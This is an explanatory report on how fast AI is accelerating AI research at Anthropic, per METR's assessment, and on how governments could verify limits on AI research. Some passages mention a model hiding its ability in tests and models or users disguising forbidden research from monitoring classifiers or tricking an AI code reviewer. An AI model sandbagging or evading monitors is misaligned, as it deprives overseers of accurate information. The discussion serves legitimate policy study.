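| Uplift from coding agents | 2.5–2.8× |
| Speed of research | 1.7–1.8× |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.4–1.5× |

All five rows can be true at once. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was well short of a doubling, and an uplift above two is consistent with that estimate.

Direct measurements of uplift would be better than inferences from code, but they are getting harder to make. People's own estimates of their speedup are unreliable. In METR's trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR could not simply repeat the trial, because too many developers now prefer to work with AI.

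In February, METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on 5,305 transcripts of coding-agent sessions from seven of its own technical staff. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time without AI ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the actual time. Even a precise figure would cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, some of which they might never have done by hand.

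### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment started with the models' results rather than the work that went into them. The most detailed summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

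The data covered both public and unreleased models. METR also received figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

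METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

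The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's evidence supports. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, so the newest scores are less informative. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warned that a company may tune its models to its own benchmarks. This would make its scores rise faster than its models' general ability.

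When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, progress at Anthropic would have accelerated less than its own index suggests.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

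The 80 per cent figure is very hard for an outsider to assess, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

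### Did AI cause the acceleration?

A late change in training methods could also explain some of METR's result. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's models didn't start improving about twice as fast until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off gain a year later.

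This would also help explain the lower figure for all developers. If the earlier period already includes OpenAI's acceleration, the earlier trend is steeper and the later one stands out less. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025. Its argument that AI is responsible for today's pace depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Future data will provide a simple test, because a one-off gain from a new training method should fade as the method matures, whereas an acceleration caused by AI should continue or grow as the agents improve.

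Tadepalli accepts that research has accelerated but gives chips more of the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, which leaves research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more chips, since they would have more ideas to test. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company gives them K times as much compute. By Greenblatt's formula, research speeds up by

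$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, AI assistance accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and chips for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to chips. The remaining 20 per cent is unexplained.

Tadepalli infers the growth in chips from Anthropic's incentives instead of observing it, but extra chips may have been expensive or slow to arrive. If research compute had grown only as K^0.3, AI would again account for about 80 per cent of the joint effect. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article by an AI model, reports Tadepalli's reply that the cost of additional compute would then have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also mentions a researcher, interviewed by METR, who felt limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. The interview supports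 Tadepalli's assumption that chips matter, but it doesn't establish how many Anthropic added, which the company could show with one internal chart.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then without AI its researchers would have been less productive and it would have had fewer chips. Both figures could then be right, because METR's would describe a world without AI assistance and Tadepalli's would describe a world with the assistance but no additional chips.

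Compute controls can slow AI research more if the speed-up comes from growth in both compute and labour than if it comes from AI labour alone. If a company's research has become 2.5 times as fast and Tadepalli is right, both its labour and its compute grew 2.5-fold. A rule that kept research compute on its old path would then have limited the speed-up to 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. If AI labour produced the whole speed-up, the same rule would have had no effect.

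Both readings imply the same effect from a cut below today's level. Under Greenblatt's formula, the company would return to its old pace with 13 per cent of its current research compute, regardless of how it reached its current speed. The dispute should therefore affect opinions about freezing research compute more than about cutting it. A freeze is most useful if companies would otherwise expand their compute each time their agents improve, and Tadepalli favours rules that restrict research compute for this reason.

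### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubling to the uplift that could have caused it. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast. With algorithms responsible for two thirds of progress, the factor is

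$$\frac{2 - 1/3}{2/3} = 2.5$$

Cotra estimates that AI has made research two to three times faster. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute has not changed, the uplift to labour must be the square of this, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so uplift must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks it may have reached about ten after several months, close to the twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff have informally reported. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

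The inference depends on its assumption about compute. If the supply of chips grows proportionally, as Tadepalli assumes, algorithms need an uplift of only 2.5 to improve 2.5 times as fast. Without extra chips, the required uplift is 5.3 using Greenblatt's exponents, and ten with Cotra's allowance for harder ideas. A doubling of progress is therefore compatible with any uplift between 2.5 and ten, and forecasts differ greatly depending on which value is used. The staff's own reports don't settle which value is right, given how badly programmers judged their speed in METR's trial.

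### The twofold trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly automation rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in its filing for the stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

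Each disputed point in METR's assessment affects whether that is right. If the pace of research has risen to 1.9 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times. With Tadepalli's 44 per cent, the figure is 1.4. The threshold may not require AI to achieve the doubling alone, and it is unclear how the policy would treat chips that Anthropic bought because its AI had become more useful.

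Anthropic also decides what to tell the public about its position. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two, with less confidence than before because its tests were saturating. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic considered an overall speed-up above two plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report would have been more informative if it had put the speed-up at roughly two.

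METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the other evidence was private, including internal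 tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### Metrics for routine reporting

METR's assessment took a team nearly three months, so a regulator would need simpler measures to follow many companies continuously. Anthropic proposed three measures in September, including the share of research that AI performs. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. A forecast of AI's share of the work is not enough to determine how fast capabilities would then improve.

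The Centre for the Governance of AI has proposed a longer list of metrics that gives more weight to the consequences of automation. One metric tracks how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and another tracks defects in AI-produced research. A rise in both at once would be a serious warning, because AI would be making more of the important decisions while its work was getting worse. Some figures would be commercially sensitive or reveal information about individual employees, so companies might give those only to auditors or senior officials.

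These lists would help a government see whether people still supervise the research, which a capability index doesn't measure. They are less useful for enforcing a limit on how fast the research goes. A company could report that AI does 95 per cent of its research when progress is slow, or 60 per cent when progress is very fast.

### Would the measures survive a company that wants to mislead?

A company's incentive to report a high or low figure depends on how the figure will be used. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic published its unaudited figures on automation days after it filed to go public, when impressive numbers could have attracted investors. A company that faced restrictions once AI doubled the speed of its research would have an incentive to report a lower figure.

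A company can easily understate the share of work done by AI. Employees could submit an agent's code under their own names, or the company could define "research" to exclude the tasks it has automated most. An auditor with the agents' logs could catch crude attempts. Uplift is an even weaker measure, because it compares the present with an imaginary company that has the same staff but no AI, which nobody can inspect. Anyone who runs a survey to estimate uplift can influence the answer by choosing the participants and the wording.

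Acceleration is harder to fake because it depends on how the models perform, but a company could still understate it by leaving out its strongest models. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. A company could also understate acceleration by revising the scores of its old models. Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15.5 points a year, and an acceleration of 1.9 puts the current rate at about 29. If new scores for old models raised the earlier rate to 20, the acceleration would fall to about 1.5 without any change in the current models. Regulators could require companies to preserve their old models so that an evaluator could retest every generation on new benchmarks.

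So far, evaluators have depended heavily on information from the companies they evaluate. When METR (2026) assessed the research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including a variant of the nanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. This is a reasonable way to learn from a cooperative company, but METR would have had few ways to expose false scores.

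A determined cheat could therefore defeat any one of these measures used alone. The acceleration measure would be the hardest to cheat, provided an evaluator can run the tests and has every model. To be sure it has every model, the evaluator needs accounts of what the company's chips are doing. A rival government would also have to accept an evaluator inside the company, or trust a result without seeing the main evidence for it.

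### Can a trigger work in time?

An evaluator can only detect acceleration after it has happened, and small accelerations take longest to detect. A company that speeds up from the old rate of 15.5 points a year to 1.9 times that rate pulls ahead of its former trend by about 1.2 points a month. If individual models typically score up to 4 points above or below the trend, it takes three and a half months for the gap to exceed this noise. If the company speeds up to only 1.3 times the old rate, it takes ten months.

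Review adds a further delay. On 5 November, METR published its view of the models that had been in use on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about nine points in that time, which would have taken seven months at the old rate. An evaluator based permanently inside the company could shorten this delay, but a trend would still take months to appear.

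Forecasts might fill the gap, since Anthropic's threshold also applies when the company expects to reach a doubling, but their recent record isn't encouraging. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who has studied the question more closely than most, had predicted a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Leading indicators gave an earlier signal. Anthropic's code output had passed five times its baseline by the first quarter of 2026, and in July, four months before METR's assessment, Kwa used the second-quarter figure to argue that uplift was probably above two. METR had asked Anthropic for more indicators like this in its review of the February report. Such indicators are easier to manipulate and only loosely related to progress, so they are a poor basis for ordering a company to stop, but they are good enough for deciding when an evaluator should test the models.

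A regulator could also set the trigger below the threshold that worries it. With a trigger at 1.5, an evaluator could underestimate the speedup by a quarter and still warn the regulator before the pace of progress had doubled. The analysis that gave 2.9 for Anthropic would meet this trigger and the one that gave 1.1 would not, so the parties would have to agree on the benchmarks, the baseline period and the treatment of unreleased models before anyone knew whom each choice favoured.

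## Verifying limits on research itself

A government that saw AI research speeding up dangerously might want to stop some of it, and would then have to check that the research had stopped, including in rival states. An experiment may need only a few hundred lines of code and a handful of chips, and one researcher can explain the result to another in a conversation. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research anyway. In June 2026, Scher examined how governments could verify such restrictions and remained uncertain how easy verification would be.

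The treaty covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the treaty's verification. This includes better training methods for general-purpose models, decentralised training, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

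Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include it in their proposal partly because a single discovery can undo a limit on compute with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

### Who might break the rules

Scher considers three types of violator. A government might run a secret project with tight security and hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might do forbidden work, although such companies generally obey the law and inspectors know where they are. Rogue academics might continue their research out of conviction, but with few resources they would probably progress slowly unless they found an entirely new approach.

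Few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for a broader count. Most of these people would probably obey a law with serious penalties, and Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If 30,000 people do such research today, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000. This guess is speculative, and a state that protected its own scientists from prosecution could keep a much larger share at work.

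### Scher's catalogue

Scher presents the catalogue of 28 mechanisms as early work. The mechanisms fall into four groups by target and are ranked within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

| Target | Number | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Controlled work environments |
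| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Allowing chips to run only approved models |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

Five of the 28 measures support verification but are not checks themselves. For example, national leaders could declare publicly that joining a secret AI project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find covert projects, and automated review of code and inference the best ways to monitor declared organisations. Reviewing training runs is also especially valuable because it could stop a covert project from using declared chips.

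### Finding a secret project

A whistleblower programme needs a secure way to report, protection from retaliation and preferably a reward. Scher takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee who reports a bank can expect the authorities' protection, but a scientist in a secret state project would be reporting the authorities themselves. MIRI's treaty would therefore require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It leaves out cash rewards, which governments might see as payment for betraying their country.

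Intelligence agencies could watch known laboratories and researchers for signs such as hiring or chip rentals, and search for unknown projects. As precedents, Scher cites arms control treaties that protect each side's monitoring and the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of searching published scientific papers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four clear clandestine nuclear efforts that other countries have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, though the count can't include any that went undetected. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect because it needs relatively few chips.

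An agency that suspects a site needs a way to inspect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. MIRI's proposed treaty would require access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country.

However, the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries most capable of running a large secret project would then have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to watch each other.

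### Reading code and conversations

An AI system could read all of a declared organisation's production and research code, along with its experiment logs and research documents. It would report only what inspectors needed to know, for instance that a program contained a new training algorithm, so they wouldn't see the company's other secrets. Software companies already use AI to review code, but mostly to find bugs and security flaws.

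Inspectors would have to confirm that the reviewer saw all the code and that nobody could trick it into approving forbidden work. They would also have to deal with its mistakes. If a company made 20,000 code changes a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would have to examine 20 false alarms a day.

Scher would also place full-time auditors in some organisations. An auditor on site could notice a team whose work never reached the automated reviewer. The closest regulatory precedent for this kind of access is in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American plant since 1978.

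Inference monitoring would apply a similar check to AI agents. Classifiers would scan a model's instructions, tool use and output for signs of forbidden research. This could distinguish research from other inference, which power measurements can't do. Many AI companies already run classifiers on their own services to catch prohibited uses. Adding AI research to those prohibited uses would be fairly easy, in Scher's view, but proving to outsiders that the classifiers covered every relevant chip would be much harder. Users or models could also disguise the research.

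### From a hidden cluster to declared chips

A covert group that finds a better algorithm may still want far more chips to use it. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on declared chips and check that every method is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. In its treaty, MIRI suggests a list of approved methods for this check.

Scher and colleagues give no precedent for this review. The nearest one in the treaty is the START nuclear agreement, which they cite as a precedent for monitoring chips in general. Under START, the two sides shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and each side could use the data to check the performance of the other's missiles.

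Suppose a group hides 64 H100 chips, four times the number the treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier, these chips could perform about 6.6 × 10²² operations a month, enough for 66 experiments of 10²¹ operations each. The group discovers a method that cuts the compute needed for training to a fifth. It wants to use the method in a run of 10²⁴ operations, the largest the treaty permits. The run would take about 15 months on the hidden chips and 29 days on 1,000 declared chips.

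Until the group tries to use the declared chips, only a whistleblower, an intelligence agency or a record of missing chips is likely to expose the group. When it submits its training code, a reviewer could notice the unapproved method. If the group left the method out of that code, inspectors who re-ran part of the training should get a result that doesn't match the saved copy.

The finished model might also be good enough to suggest that research had continued. By Ho and colleagues' equation, a fivefold gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 points. That is nearly as much as better algorithms and data have recently added per year at the frontier, so it should stand out if research has supposedly stopped. But better training data could also explain the gain, and a model might hide its ability in tests. Scher would treat such a result as grounds for investigation,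 since it can't prove a violation.

The group could also avoid the declared chips. With its new method, the 64 hidden chips could match an ordinary run of 10²⁴ operations in about three months. Training review would still have kept the discovery out of the largest data centres, so the damage would depend on how many chips the group had hidden.

### When AI can do the research

A secret project currently needs both experts and chips. Scher identifies a turning point at which AI models do AI research well enough that human experts are no longer needed. A secret project with a copy of such a model would then need only compute. Companies could try to secure these models, but Scher doubts that their defences would stop a well-resourced state from stealing one.

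Replacing human researchers with AI systems would weaken the verification methods that currently look best. At least five of Scher's eight mechanisms for dealing with covert projects depend on people who might talk, be caught in a sting, or refuse to take part. AI systems are also easy to copy, and small models can run on consumer hardware.

However, automation would make some declared research easier to inspect. A company could record everything its AI agents read and wrote, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than recording its employees in the same way. Inspectors could then learn more about research in known data centres but have fewer ways to discover research elsewhere. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest challenge, because they can run both the experiments and the AI researchers.

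This makes finding chips more important again. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined which parts of enforcement would fail first as dangerous capabilities needed less compute. They expect that inspectors will be able to monitor known chips and track new ones even at low thresholds, but that hidden chips will become too hard to find, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of them to search.

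Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, Epoch AI located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, leaving hundreds of thousands to millions with no known owner. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so intelligence agencies with legal powers and access to sales records should do better. Even so, Scher and colleagues, whose treaty sets a limit of 16 chips, think finding clusters of fewer than 100 could become quite difficult.

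Koopmanschap and Barten also found that existing proposals pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. The critics are therefore right that verification research has gaps, but one of the most serious, finding hidden chips, is a hardware problem.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic in Plan A, its proposal for a US–Chinese agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. But the remaining 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, hundreds of times the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. One of the plan's authors acknowledges in *additional research for plan a* that the team disagreed about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. The author is much less worried if an agreement begins at least a year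 before AI can automate coding.

Plan A would let declared compute grow while strictly limiting new algorithms. It argues that algorithms can leak to a covert project but chips can't, so the declared projects would pull ahead. Tom Davidson has criticised this as adding "dry tinder", because if the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly turn a much larger stock of chips to capabilities research.

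### The time left to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a related danger. Two countries agree to pause capabilities research while one is six months ahead, but both keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a programme that secretly restarts after a year can work twice as fast as it could have when the pause began.

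If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. That is longer than its six-month lag because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader's methods, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it then needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. The longer the follower waits, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, even though the gap between their declared models hasn't changed.

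Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a government from cheating. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheat who is discovered in time ends up in the race. If p is the probability of timely discovery, cheating does not pay when

$$1.0\,p + 3.2\,(1-p) \le 2.5$$

so p has to be at least 0.32. As the time available for discovery shrinks, monitoring has to work faster to maintain that probability. At the start of the pause, inspectors could take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme. After two years, the average would have to be 15 months.

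Faster monitoring costs more, and eventually the cost exceeds what a country gains from cooperating. With Gan's numbers, this happens when the time left to respond falls below 6.9 months. The table gives the last point in a planned 36-month pause at which both countries would still choose to cooperate.

| Assumption | Last month of voluntary cooperation |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
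| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Restarting takes one month after discovery | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Cooperation never starts |

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss, even though in the main scenario a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the most advanced capability level first. When Gan uses the scenario's own, much higher risk of catastrophe, a country would at first rather keep waiting than join a race. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, and cooperation ends after 10.4 months.

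The more general result is that growing compute makes a pause harder to maintain. MIRI's treaty could slow that growth, because it would give the Executive Council the power to limit chip production. Chip monitoring would help too. In Gan's model, the cheating country secretly resumes its whole research programme, but it would need much longer to catch up if inspectors could confine it to a small hidden cluster.

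Deterrence may also be too low a standard. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive in the main example, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. People who think one secret project could cause human extinction would want a much higher chance of discovery, which would make monitoring more expensive.

### What the checks would cost

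The most intrusive mechanisms would put researchers under surveillance. Scher considers monitoring software on work devices, secure offices without personal phones, and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors work as a screening tool. MIRI's treaty would let an international body monitor where people who once worked on restricted topics are employed. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

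Scher and colleagues answer that the current course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This is a strong argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts it will come soon would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to avoid a speculative danger. Whistleblower programmes are easier to defend on either view, because they don't require the authorities to watch everyone.

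American law shows the risks of restricting knowledge. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside government. The courts have not resolved whether this violates free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled it. Arms export rules also held back private development of cryptography until 1996.

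Permitted work would suffer as well. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. Such a model would probably be worse at ordinary programming too. Companies might have to register research plans in advance and submit results before publishing them. Automation could make this faster than medical ethics reviews, but a cautious reviewer would still delay harmless projects.

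Verification could also leak the knowledge it was meant to keep from spreading. An automated reviewer that reported only violations would limit this risk. But under MIRI's treaty, the technical body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China, including any training methods that inspectors had collected. A covert project could then use this information, though neither country could do so openly.

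All of these checks also depend on a definition of forbidden research, which Scher deliberately leaves to others. The treaty exempts work on particular applications, but a method that trained a medical model with a tenth of the usual data might work just as well for a general one. A narrow definition would miss such methods, but one broad enough to catch them could cover much of machine learning. Scher accepts that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

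Plan A would make nearly all AI research, including experiments and training code, visible to everyone, so governments wouldn't have to settle the definition in advance. They could ban particular practices as they came to understand the dangers. A METR employee argues in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* that this would also make known companies almost trivial to check, because rival researchers could see what they were doing. The companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A covert project would reveal nothing and could read everyone else's results, so governments would still have to find its chips.
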